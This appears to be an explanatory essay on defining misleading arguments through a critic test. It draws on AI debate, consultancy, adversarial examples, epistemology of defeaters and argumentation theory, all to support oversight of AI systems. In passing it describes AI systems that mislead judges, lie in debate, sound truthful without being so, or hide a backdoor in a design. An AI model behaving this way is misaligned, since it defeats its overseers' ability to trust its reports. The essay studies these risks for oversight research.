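# Defining misleading arguments by what a competent critic could expose

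## What makes an argument misleading when nobody can check the answer?

In everyday use, a misleading argument leads its listener to a false conclusion. Anyone who applies that definition has to know which conclusion is true. A teacher marking a proof usually knows, but people also argue about questions whose answers nobody can check. On those questions, nobody can use the everyday definition to tell misleading arguments from sound ones.

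This has become a practical problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under control, because developers want these systems to do work that people cannot easily check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is any good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they could not write down how. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors of judgement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives open-ended research and summaries of very long documents as examples of tasks with no correct answers available for training.

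One response is to define a misleading argument as one that would not survive competent criticism, rather than one whose conclusion is false. Machine learning already has a precise definition of a misleading image input, and comparing the two shows what the new definition loses.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, described in the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a model labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too slight for the eye to notice, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

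The recipe for that image comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They add to the image x a small disturbance

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's internal settings, and J is the cost, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, which direction of change raises the cost. The attacker keeps only the direction and shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount ε. No single pixel changes much, but a great many small changes all push the output the same way.

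The formula includes the correct label. An attacker can avoid using it by pushing the image towards a chosen wrong label, but knowing that the chosen label is wrong still requires knowing the right one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this dependence explicit in its definition. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example to x if it lies within a fixed distance of x, if a "ground-truth classifier" g puts both images in the same class, and if the classifier under attack gets x right and x′ wrong. The textbook interprets g as the way a human would classify the images, so the definition relies on human judgment for the correct answer.

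If an adversarial example were defined as an input on which a model departs from human judgement, nobody could ever make one for humans, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They insist that the definition must depend on a mistake, and give the example of guessing whether a number is prime, which has a right answer that a person in a hurry will often miss. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) also appeals to "some absolute standard of correct behavior", with human labels as perhaps the best approximation to it in object recognition.

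Elsayed and colleagues needed such a standard for people in their own experiment. They showed 38 subjects pictures for roughly 63 milliseconds each and asked, for instance, whether the animal was a cat or a dog. The correct answer was the label a human had given the unaltered picture, and the alterations were small enough that a viewer with no time limit would still see the same animal. The altered pictures swayed the hurried viewers away from the correct answer. Google DeepMind (2024) later reported a similar, subtle effect, although people could still see the original object clearly.

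The researchers could call the hurried viewers mistaken because they had a clean original to compare with, and because nobody doubts what an unhurried person sees in a picture of a cat. An argument about economic policy has no clean original, and there isn't always someone whose unhurried opinion settles the matter. With images, researchers could measure an attack's success by counting misclassifications. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find that even for chatbot text, researchers can no longer say plainly when an attack has succeeded, because whether an output is harmful is partly a matter of opinion.

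### The critic test

A question can have a right answer even when there is no answer key. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists reasons why a person may be unable to give that answer: bias, missing expertise, or a problem that takes more computation than a human can manage. It suggests that the right answer could be the one the person would give without those limits, with all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they wanted. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The definition is appealing, but nobody can create those conditions to find out what the person would say.

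The critic test is a more modest relative. Call the person or model that hears an argument the judge, and the answer the judge gives the verdict. An argument is misleading, on this test, if a competent critic could get the judge it convinced to reverse the verdict. (The precise statement needs more care than this, mostly about what counts as a reversal.)

Suppose a judge is deciding whether to interview a job applicant, and an arguer persuades the judge by pointing to a prize on the applicant's résumé. A critic with the same résumé and links then finds that the prize went to someone else with the same name, and the judge changes the verdict. We can call the first argument misleading without knowing whether the applicant would have been good at the job or what the arguer intended. Not needing to know intent matters particularly for AI systems. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that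 a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best, and could mislead them without intending to.

One candidate for the critic is a stronger judge whom people have reason to trust, someone with more time or expertise than the first judge. The unhurried viewer of the cat pictures is a small-scale example. A similar idea comes up in the discussion of *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post that tries to protect AI oversight from judges who are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. A reader asked how anyone could measure that fraction without true answers to compare with. The reply was that in some cases bigger teams with more expertise and time can produce more accurate answers, which give some evidence about the error rate.

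The other candidate is an opponent with the same evidence as the arguer and comparable ability and computing power. This critic has to know what the arguer knows and have a reason to object, but it doesn't have to be generally wiser than the judge or have the judge's trust. The theory for this second candidate is more developed because a proposal for training AI systems is based on it.

### Debate and consultancy

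Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from a ladder of difficulty. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others a person cannot do but can judge, such as a robot's backflip. For harder tasks the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, so that somebody has to point it out, and the objection may have a flaw of its own. Their proposal is to let two AI agents fight this out in a game:

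1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The judge's instruction can be as simple as giving the win to the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The debates are for training, so once training is over, the system can stop at the second step and just answer.

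The model for this definition is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move was good, but can have a second copy of the program reply, let the two play to the end, and count the score.

In their worked example, two agents debate the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. At this point the judge would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge switches back to Bali, and Bob wins if Alice has nothing to add.

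The critic test needs to require a stable reversal of the verdict, meaning one that the best further reply cannot undo. Alice's passport objection reversed the verdict for Bali, but only for one statement, so it would be odd to call Bob's case for Bali misleading. Bob's answer about the expedited service produced a stable reversal, so Alice's objection misled the judge, even if she believed it.

The debate leaves out nearly everything one might say about Alaska and Bali. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* sketches another line it could have taken, in which Alice says Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Alice loses that one as well. If Alice is good at foreseeing which lines will win, her choice of the passport line is evidence that the other lines would have gone no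 better for her, so the judge learns something about all the possible debates from a single one. The inference fails if Alice is a poor debater. For the same reason, an agent may not change its answer midway. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides expect to learn something.

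The vacation debate ends when the agent who is behind resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after the second statement, having forgotten about passports, and just as sure of Alaska after the third, not having heard of expedited passport service. A judge who feels sure can conclude only that no objection has come to mind.

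*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used the opposite rule, letting the judge decide when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. People debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read. In 33% of the cases where the judge got the answer wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. It is unknown whether another round would have corrected those verdicts, but they are the kind of error the 2018 rule should prevent.

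This rule makes the decision depend on the opponent's confidence rather than the judge's, but an opponent who gives up may have missed the flaw. Irving and colleagues therefore require the two agents to be about equally strong, because if Alice is much stronger, she may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute. This is easy to arrange for AI agents, since one model can play both sides. The method is also not working if each new statement is still changing the judge's mind when the debate reaches its limit on the number of statements, though researchers can at least detect this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

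Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a one-sided comparison for debate. A single expert, the consultant, defends an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judge can question the consultant for as long as seems useful, and the consultant gets twice as much space per round as a debater, so that the judge reads as much argument as in a debate. But no opposing expert replies, so when a consultancy ends, we know only that the judge has heard enough. Michael and colleagues meant it to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, in which a system learns to sound truthful to people who can't tell whether it is.

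Experiments of this kind use questions that have an answer key, which the researchers hide from the judge but need in order to count the judge's errors. Any conclusions they draw about questions without a key are therefore extrapolations.

### The central claim

Irving and colleagues raise the worry that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible may be reckless. They considered rewarding both agents for honesty instead, but rejected this because "we have no a priori definition of honesty". Two agents with a shared reward could agree on statements that sound consistent and are all false. No agent in their game earns a reward for fooling the human, and they are glad of this partly because they do not know in advance what fooling the human means. Instead of defining it, they say the judge should punish misleading behaviour when the other player has revealed it as misleading. This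 is close to the critic test with an equal opponent as the critic.

This approach depends on whether the opponent can expose a misleading argument. The central claim of *AI safety via debate* is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, an agent that lies against a well-matched opponent can expect to lose, and the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper does not prove the claim for human judges, and calls it an empirical question for any particular setting.

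Its own experiment was small. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were picked at random. In the debate version, one player argued for the true digit and a liar argued for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The true digit won on 88.9% of the images against the most successful of the nine possible lies for each image. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit at the start, the figure fell to 74.4%. The result is encouraging for cases where a debater misleads by selecting evidence, but the players could not lie about the pixels themselves, and the experiment did not test a judge with entrenched beliefs.

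Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and they have no firm answer. If refuting the falsehood is harder than telling it, Bob loses despite being right, and the critic test classifies a misleading argument as sound. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests there may be a threshold. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust once someone points out the bias would do better with debate than without it, while a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias would do worse. The paper doesn't measure where that threshold lies and describes the whole picture as only an intuition.

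## How can the definition be stated precisely?

Write J(q, x) for the verdict that a judge gives on question q after hearing argument x, and J(q, x, y) for the verdict after a critic has added the reply y. The simplest precise version of the critic test needs only one reply:

*x is misleading if there is a reply y such that J(q, x, y) ≠ J(q, x).*

This single-reply version counts far too many arguments as misleading, as Alice's passport objection showed. It doesn't require y to be true or even fair, so a glib enough critic could make almost any argument fail.

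The stable-reversal version gives the arguer a chance to answer:

*x is misleading if there is a reply y such that, for every further reply z, J(q, x, y, z) ≠ J(q, x).*

The arguer may also say nothing, so z can be silence. Any argument that is misleading on this version is therefore misleading on the single-reply version too, but the converse doesn't hold.

### A small argument tree

Suppose a judge has to decide whether waste from a factory killed the fish in a river, and answers yes whenever that seems more than 50% likely. The arguer points out that fish died only downstream of the factory, which raises the judge's estimate to 80%. The critic can choose between two replies, and the arguer has one answer to each.

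| Critic's reply | Judge's estimate | Arguer's answer | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a hot week, and warm water holds less oxygen | 35% | The water upstream was just as warm, and the fish there lived | 75% |
| Fish have died on this stretch in other summers | 45% | The factory released waste in those summers too | 70% |

A critic who needs only a single reply mentions the heat, the judge drops to 35%, and the argument counts as misleading. Under the stable-reversal version the critic has to think a step further. After each reply the arguer takes the better of answering and keeping quiet, and the critic picks the reply that leaves the judge lowest:

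min( max(35, 75), max(45, 70) ) = min(75, 70) = 70

The judge still says yes, so the argument is not misleading. The critic's best reply has also changed. The heat makes a bigger impression at first, but the earlier summers leave slightly more doubt once the arguer has answered.

Suppose instead that the arguer had said a laboratory found the factory's chemical in the dead fish, bringing the judge's confidence to 85%. The critic replies that the laboratory tested fish from another river, and the judge's confidence falls to 30%. The arguer can only praise the laboratory's record, which raises it to 40%. Both versions of the definition classify this argument as misleading.

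The stable-reversal version has a weakness too, because z may itself be misleading. Suppose the upstream thermometer had not worked since May. If the critic gets another turn and says so, the judge's confidence falls from 75% to 40%. Ignoring the point about the heat would not have helped the arguer, since the judge would have stayed at 35%. So the original argument about the fish does turn out to be misleading, but only after three further statements.

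Each extra turn for the critic adds a "there is" to the definition, and each extra turn for the arguer adds a "for every". Using the logician's symbols ∃ and ∀, a longer exchange has the form

∃y₁ ∀z₁ ∃y₂ ∀z₂ … J(q, x, y₁, z₁, y₂, z₂, …) ≠ J(q, x).

### The settings of the test

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a formal game and lists everything needed to define it fully. The situation determines which worlds are possible and how likely each one is, which questions and answers exist, and which experiments the judge can run to check a claim. The designer chooses the rest, including the language, the arguments a debater may make at each turn, when the debate ends, and the payoffs.

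Their list also contains a function τ that measures how far an answer is from the truth. The payoffs depend on the dialogue and the judge's experiment, but not on τ, which researchers use only to work out how far the winning answer was from the right one. The critic test can therefore omit τ, but then whoever uses the test cannot calculate its error rate.

The class of critics matters most. "There is a reply" could mean merely that some string of words exists, and among all possible texts there may well be a decisive objection that nobody will ever think of. For the test to be usable, y has to be something that a critic of a stated kind can produce in a stated time. The arguer needs similar limits. If z could be anything at all, a brilliant enough arguer might rescue every bad argument. (Critics with bounded computing power face a further difficulty, since a flaw can be much harder to find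 than to hide.)

The definition must also specify what evidence the critic may use. If critics may use later discoveries, a careful argument from 1990 counts as misleading because of a measurement made in 2020. Equal access avoids this by giving the critic the same evidence as the arguer. The test is then fair to the arguer, but an argument can pass it and still leave the judge with a false belief.

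How long the exchange should be depends on the question. Kovařík and Carey study this in a toy model they call feature debate. The world is a list of numbers, the question is about some function of those numbers, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge reasons perfectly but hears at most N arguments from each side. They prove that N rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most N numbers, since either debater can then reveal all of those numbers alone.

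A puzzle with coins shows why both halves of that condition matter. Suppose the question is whether three hidden coins show an even number of heads. Someone who has seen only two of the coins still can't tell. With two turns each, a debater who wants to keep the judge uncertain can spend both turns on irrelevant facts, and the judge stays at 50% whatever the other debater reveals. With three turns each, stalling no longer works, because the other debater can reveal all three coins.

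In a short exchange it also matters who speaks last. Let f̂(i, j) be the judge's final estimate after the first debater has revealed number i and the second has revealed number j. Then

maxᵢ minⱼ f̂(i, j) ≤ minᵢ maxⱼ f̂(i, j).

On the left, the debater who wants a high estimate goes first, and on the right that debater goes second. Going second is never worse, because the second debater can see what the first one chose. Kovařík and Carey therefore choose who goes first at random. Anyone applying the critic test could run it twice, once with the critic speaking last and once with the arguer speaking last. If the results differ, the exchange was probably too short to settle the matter.

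Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue for ignorance when no exchange of the permitted length can settle a question. In a 100-step debate about who wins a board game, Alice can say that the game will take too long to decide, then play to delay while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob hasn't won by the hundredth step, Alice has made her point. She has to establish this by argument, because otherwise any debater could escape a hard question by pleading ignorance. The critic test needs a similar third outcome, "undecided", for arguments that can't be judged without replies beyond the limit.

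The same judge has to evaluate both x alone and x followed by y. If two people each hear one version, their verdicts may differ only because they are different people. Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as a fixed part of the rules rather than as a player. In the experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained the judge before the debates and kept it fixed during them. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the right answers, which wouldn't be available in a real application.

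Finally, judges are not perfectly consistent. Suppose a judge changes the verdict one time in ten when asked the question again, and three times in ten after hearing a critic's reply. The reply clearly had an effect, but it would be a stretch to say that it reversed the verdict. The definition needs a threshold, which should be set relative to how often the judge changes the verdict without a reply. Persuasion experiments give some idea of how often skilled arguers change people's minds.

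With these settings in place, the definition reads:

*Argument x on question q is misleading for judge J, relative to a class of critics C, a length n and a threshold p, if some critic in C can reply in such a way that, whatever a comparable arguer answers within n statements, J ends with a verdict different from J(q, x) with probability at least p.*

### What longer exchanges can settle

Computer scientists can say exactly how much extra rounds of debate add, at least in an idealised case. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Such programs are the usual model of what a computer can do in practice. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

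| Statements | Question the judge settles | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Without debaters, H has to find the answer alone, but with one debater, H only has to check what the debater offers, as a person might check a completed sudoku. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check in this way. With a second debater, the first debater's statement x has to hold up against every possible reply y. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Perfect play in turn-limited Go is one such problem.

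The proof is short because it relies on a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a chain of alternating ∃ and ∀ quantifiers ending in a polynomial-time check. The judge runs that check, Alice chooses the values after each ∃, and Bob chooses the values after each ∀. Alice has a winning strategy if the answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no.

A weak judge can settle a dispute about a huge calculation, such as a count of primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose also that the judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but cannot do the whole count.

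1. Alice has to split her total in two. She says that there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The four are correct, so Bob points to the three.
2. Alice splits the three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the two.
3. She splits the two into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob points to the range from 14 to 15.
4. She says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob points to 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

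Bob could have found an error however Alice split her totals, because when a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts must be wrong. If she had started with six and given true totals throughout, he would have had no error to point to. The number of rounds grows very slowly, so about 20 halvings are enough for a million numbers. In general, n halvings replace a count over the 2ⁿ numbers that n binary digits can express. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

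Alice's first claim is misleading by the critic test. Bob never tells the judge how many primes there are, and at the end the judge knows only that seven is wrong.

The same halving settles disputes about a long simulation if it involves no chance. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the lie, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

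The judge also needs to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For problems that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates. Adding cross-examination lets a debater erase the opponent's memory of the debate and demand a true-or-false answer. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this expands the class of problems that debate can decide efficiently from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

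Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, and applying them to the critic test calls for particular caution because the theorem lets us pick a suitable judge for each problem, whereas the critic test has to take the judge as given. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) brings human judgement back into the mathematics as an oracle, a black box that a procedure can consult on particular questions, preferably not often. A debate of this kind can work out what follows from the human's answers, but if the human is wrong about the last small question, such as whether 15 is prime, perfect play leads to the wrong verdict.

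The other reason is that Bob had to know which half of each claim was false. Anyone can work this out for 16 numbers, but for a very large set it may take as much computing power as the original count. The theorem guarantees that a winning reply exists, but not that a given critic can find it, so the definition should include the class of critics.

### Knowledge as undefeated belief

Philosophers arrived at a similar structure while trying to define knowledge. The traditional definition is justified true belief, and in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to it. *In Gettier's wake* (Turri, 2012) gives a typical one. A student called Linus tells Dr. Lamb that he owns a Lamborghini. He has the title in his name, drives the car to campus every day and lets her drive it. She concludes that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini. Linus has borrowed the car from a cousin with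 the same name and birthday, but her conclusion is still true because another of her students owns one. Dr. Lamb has a justified true belief, but most philosophers who consider the case say that she doesn't know.

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson (1969) and Peter Klein (1971) proposed that knowledge also requires undefeated justification. In Turri's wording, a fact F defeats the justification that evidence E gives for a belief if E supports the belief but E and F together do not. The fact that Linus doesn't own the car defeats Dr. Lamb's justification. Replacing "fact" with "reply" in this definition gives the single-reply version of the critic test.

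It also runs into the same trouble, as Lehrer and Paxson showed with the case of Tom Grabit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes the case roughly as follows. You recognize Tom as he hides a library book under his coat and leaves. Tom's mother says that he was abroad that day and that his identical twin John was at the library. If you heard this, you could no longer be confident that you saw Tom. But Mrs. Grabit is a compulsive liar, and the twin does not exist. It seems wrong to say that her remark, which you never heard, prevents you from knowing who took the book. Her remark is a misleading defeater, a fact that would undermine a well-founded belief if you learned of it.

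Lehrer and Paxson's own solution was to count a fact as a defeater only if the believer had been fully justified in thinking it false (summarised in Hauptli 2013, *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*). Dr. Lamb was fully justified in believing that Linus owned the car, so the fact that he doesn't own it qualifies, whereas Mrs. Grabit's remark is excluded because you had no view about what she might be saying.

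There was still a loophole. Suppose you have good reason to believe, wrongly, that you were born in Miami. Then "I was not born in Miami, and Mrs. Grabit says that Tom has a twin" is true, you have good reason to think it false, and it undermines your evidence. Lehrer and Paxson closed the loophole by adding that any consequence of the defeater that undermines your evidence must also be something you were justified in thinking false. Applied to critics, this rule would stop them from unsettling a judge with facts that the argument never depended on. But somebody would have to work out what the argument did depend on, which may be most of the work in a long argument.

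De Almeida and Fett (2016), in *Defeasibility and Gettierization*, defend Klein's solution, which they state as the claim that a misleading defeater always undermines evidence through a falsehood. Mrs. Grabit really does make her remark, but it undermines your evidence only by making it reasonable to believe in a twin who doesn't exist. This seems right about Tom Grabit, but it doesn't help when nobody can check the answer. If a critic could reliably tell the judge which beliefs are false, the critic test would be unnecessary.

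Other philosophers require a belief to be *ultimately* undefeated. A fact F may undermine the evidence as long as a further fact F* restores it. In Mrs. Grabit's case, F is the fact that she made her remark, and F* is her dishonesty. This is the stable-reversal version, except that philosophers may stipulate that F and F* are facts. In an actual dispute the judge hears only claims, and has to use the arguer's and the critic's further replies to decide whether those claims are true.

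Turri objects that this gives the wrong result in Dr. Lamb's case. Let F be the fact that Linus doesn't own the car, and F* the fact that the young woman in the back row owns one. Taken together with the original evidence, F and F* support the belief that some student owns a Lamborghini. So the theory implies that Dr. Lamb knows this, even though her only evidence came from a fraud.

De Almeida and Fett answer with Klein's distinction between restoring a justification and creating a new one. A fact restores the old justification only if it contradicts the falsehood the defeater relied on, as the truth about Mrs. Grabit's imaginary twin does. The young woman's car supplies a new justification, which Dr. Lamb doesn't have, and does nothing to rehabilitate Linus.

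The critic test has the same problem, and I think epistemology can help it most here. Suppose Linus's display convinces a judge that some student owns a Lamborghini, a critic exposes Linus, and the arguer then mentions the young woman. The judge's verdict returns to yes, so the stable-reversal version implies that Linus's display was not misleading.

One remedy is to require every later reply to answer the criticism rather than give a new reason for the same verdict. Irving and colleagues have a similar rule for debate, under which an agent that switches arguments loses. They also let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. That is too harsh on an argument that combines many pieces of weak evidence, so they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point and that a critic may attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. The test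 needs no change if all that matters is whether the judge reaches a sound verdict. For training an AI system, the stricter rule looks better, because otherwise the system would not be penalized for a fraudulent argument whenever an honest one was available.

Epistemologists have also argued about which evidence you haven't seen can undermine your knowledge. In one of Gilbert Harman's cases, your friend Donald has gone to Italy for the summer. To trick you, he has letters sent to you from San Francisco saying that he is there, and they are lying unopened in your pile of mail. Some philosophers would say that the letters prevent you from knowing that he is in Italy, because you could easily have read them. Others give weight to evidence that most people around you have already heard. Klein asked how many false newspaper stories about Tom's twin it would take before you no longer knew that Tom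 was the thief, and thought that reasonable people could differ. De Almeida and Fett consider this flexibility an advantage of the theory. It is also a reason to state explicitly which evidence the critic test permits, since intuition won't settle the question.

Another objection bears on the requirement that the judge stay the same. Richard Feldman imagines that Smith knows his radio is off while a station is playing a certain song. Smith could learn about the song only by having the radio on, and then he would not believe it was off, so the fact about the song seems to defeat his knowledge that the radio is off. De Almeida and Fett reply that we should add the fact to Smith's beliefs and leave everything else unchanged. We should treat a critic's reply the same way, by asking how this judge, with these beliefs, responds to y, and not what the judge would think in the different circumstances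 in which y would normally have come up.

### Arguments that stand when defended

Defeasibility theories concern one believer and one belief. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung worked out what happens when many arguments attack one another at once. Dung (1995) begins *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and sets out to make it precise.

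His framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. A set S can defend an argument if S contains an attacker for each of the argument's attackers, and the argument is then *acceptable* with respect to S. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S can defend. If the collection of arguments is finite, applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, eventually gives a set that no longer changes. This set is the *grounded extension*, the arguments that even a cautious reasoner should accept.

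Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that negotiation is impossible because the other's government doesn't recognise hers (i₁). The second replies that her government doesn't recognise his either (a). The first answers that his is a terrorist government (i₂). i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a. Nothing attacks i₂, so F(∅) = {i₂}. Since i₂ attacks the only attacker of i₁, the next step gives {i₁, i₂}. Another step changes nothing, so the first speaker wins.

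The Grabit case works the same way. Let T be the argument that you saw Tom take the book, M his mother's story about the twin, and D the argument that she is a liar. M attacks T, and D attacks M. The procedure gives first {D} and then {D, T}, so the case against Tom stands. Suppose we add a fourth argument, R, that the reports of her lying concern another woman with the same name. R attacks D, so the procedure gives first {R} and then {R, M}, and T is excluded. If no chain of attacks is circular and the judge recognises every attack, an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when an arguer could defend it in an exchange without a length limit.

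The framework also handles Dr. Lamb's case without a special rule. The fact that Linus doesn't own the car attacks the argument from his display. The argument about the young woman neither attacks another argument nor has an attacker. The grounded extension therefore contains her argument and the fact about Linus, but not the argument from his display. So the conclusion that some student owns a Lamborghini has support, even though the argument that first convinced Dr. Lamb fails.

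When two arguments attack each other and no other argument is involved, the grounded extension is empty. Dung uses a well-known example about Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. A judge who always sides with the last speaker would keep switching between these arguments for as long as the debate lasted, whereas Dung's cautious reasoner accepts neither. This gives the critic test a principled reason to return "undecided" when two arguments are deadlocked in this way.

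The framework cannot supply the list of attacks. In the quarrel between the two countries, i₂ wins because nobody has entered an answer to it, though the second speaker could surely think of one. The list also doesn't depend on the judge. It includes valid objections that the judge would never follow and omits muddled ones that the judge finds convincing. The critic test does depend on a particular judge's verdicts, so it takes experiments to find out which objections persuade that judge.

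## Should the critic be a stronger judge or an equal opponent?

The definition leaves the class of critics open, and the two candidates, a stronger judge and an equal opponent, have different weaknesses.

### A judge who knows what the arguer knows

A judge who is cleverer overall than the arguer may still fall short, because the arguer may know the one fact that matters. Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* sets a much stricter standard for AI systems. An overseer should know at least as much as anyone could reasonably say the computation it supervises knows. Christiano calls this property ascription universality.

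We can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. The computation may answer dishonestly or not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer something from its moves about which positions it treats as good. If another program outputs 1 for the number 113327, but would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, we could say that it knows 113327 is prime. The overseer has to match the beliefs that every such method ascribes to the computation.

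Christiano then has to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. Requiring the overseer to be closer to the truth on every question would be too strict, since even someone who learns a true fact will revise a few other beliefs in the wrong direction. The definition relies on trust instead. Let 𝔼¹ be the overseer's estimates, 𝔼² the computation's, and 𝔼 those of whoever is comparing the two. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

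𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Suppose you learn that the overseer estimates a bridge's safe load at 40 tonnes and the computation gives 60. If the overseer dominates the computation, your own estimate should be 40. If you would move even slightly towards 60, you must think the computation reflects something the overseer missed.

No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the complexity of the computation, and hopes it will need only slightly more than the computation does. One candidate for this overseer is a debate between perfect debaters with a human judge, so the stronger judge might consist partly of equal opponents.

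An overseer of this kind would be a strong critic. If a system proposes a computer design with a backdoor that would work, the overseer knows about the backdoor. The hard cases, which worry Christiano most, are computations that work well for reasons nobody can explain. For example, a program might search through millions of rules and find one that labels photographs accurately. The overseer would have to understand what that rule implies about each new photograph, even if the rule is hard to follow.

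*Nuances with ascription universality* points out a gap in the definition. A lookup table containing every answer from a system that deceives its programmers would be just as deceptive, but it would do no thinking in which an overseer could find a hidden belief. A reply to the post recommends examining the process that produced the table. Likewise, if a press officer sincerely believes a misleading statement, the critic has to match what the people who drafted it knew.

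### Who vouches for the stronger judge?

Dominance depends on who is comparing. You might trust a debate you judge yourself, but on this definition you can't fully trust one judged by someone else unless you believe they know everything you know.

A person who knows very little may also expect that a computation can't trick its overseer simply because they know too little to see the trick coming. In the discussion of *Towards formalizing universality*, a reader asked why anyone should rely on such a limited view. Christiano replied with an example. Suppose someone convinces you that you would expect good outcomes from an AI system if you didn't know much chemistry. Christiano thought you should be pretty happy with that, even though a chemist might foresee a disaster. This seems too generous for the critic test, because an arguer who can choose the topic has reason to pick one the judge knows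 little about. Christiano did expect to replace the definition, probably with one based on justified belief, but remarked that philosophers have long worked on that idea without producing what he needs.

Using a stronger judge also leads to a regress, because a misleading argument may convince that judge too, and we would need an even stronger judge to find out. Christiano accepts that such evaluations have to "bottom out somewhere". We can at least build trust in small steps. If we trust a method f, and f has good reasons for relying on a new method g, then an overseer that understands f can learn those reasons and so understand g. But an error early in the chain could affect every later step.

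Sandwiching experiments avoid the regress by using questions on which reliable experts already exist. The idea comes from Ajeya Cotra (2021), and the name refers to the AI model's position between non-experts, who can't do the task unaided, and experts, who do it better than the model. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using an oversight technique. Researchers use the experts to assess the results, then improve the technique and try again. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues tried the very simple technique of letting people question the model in conversation. On two sets of hard questions, it worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well".

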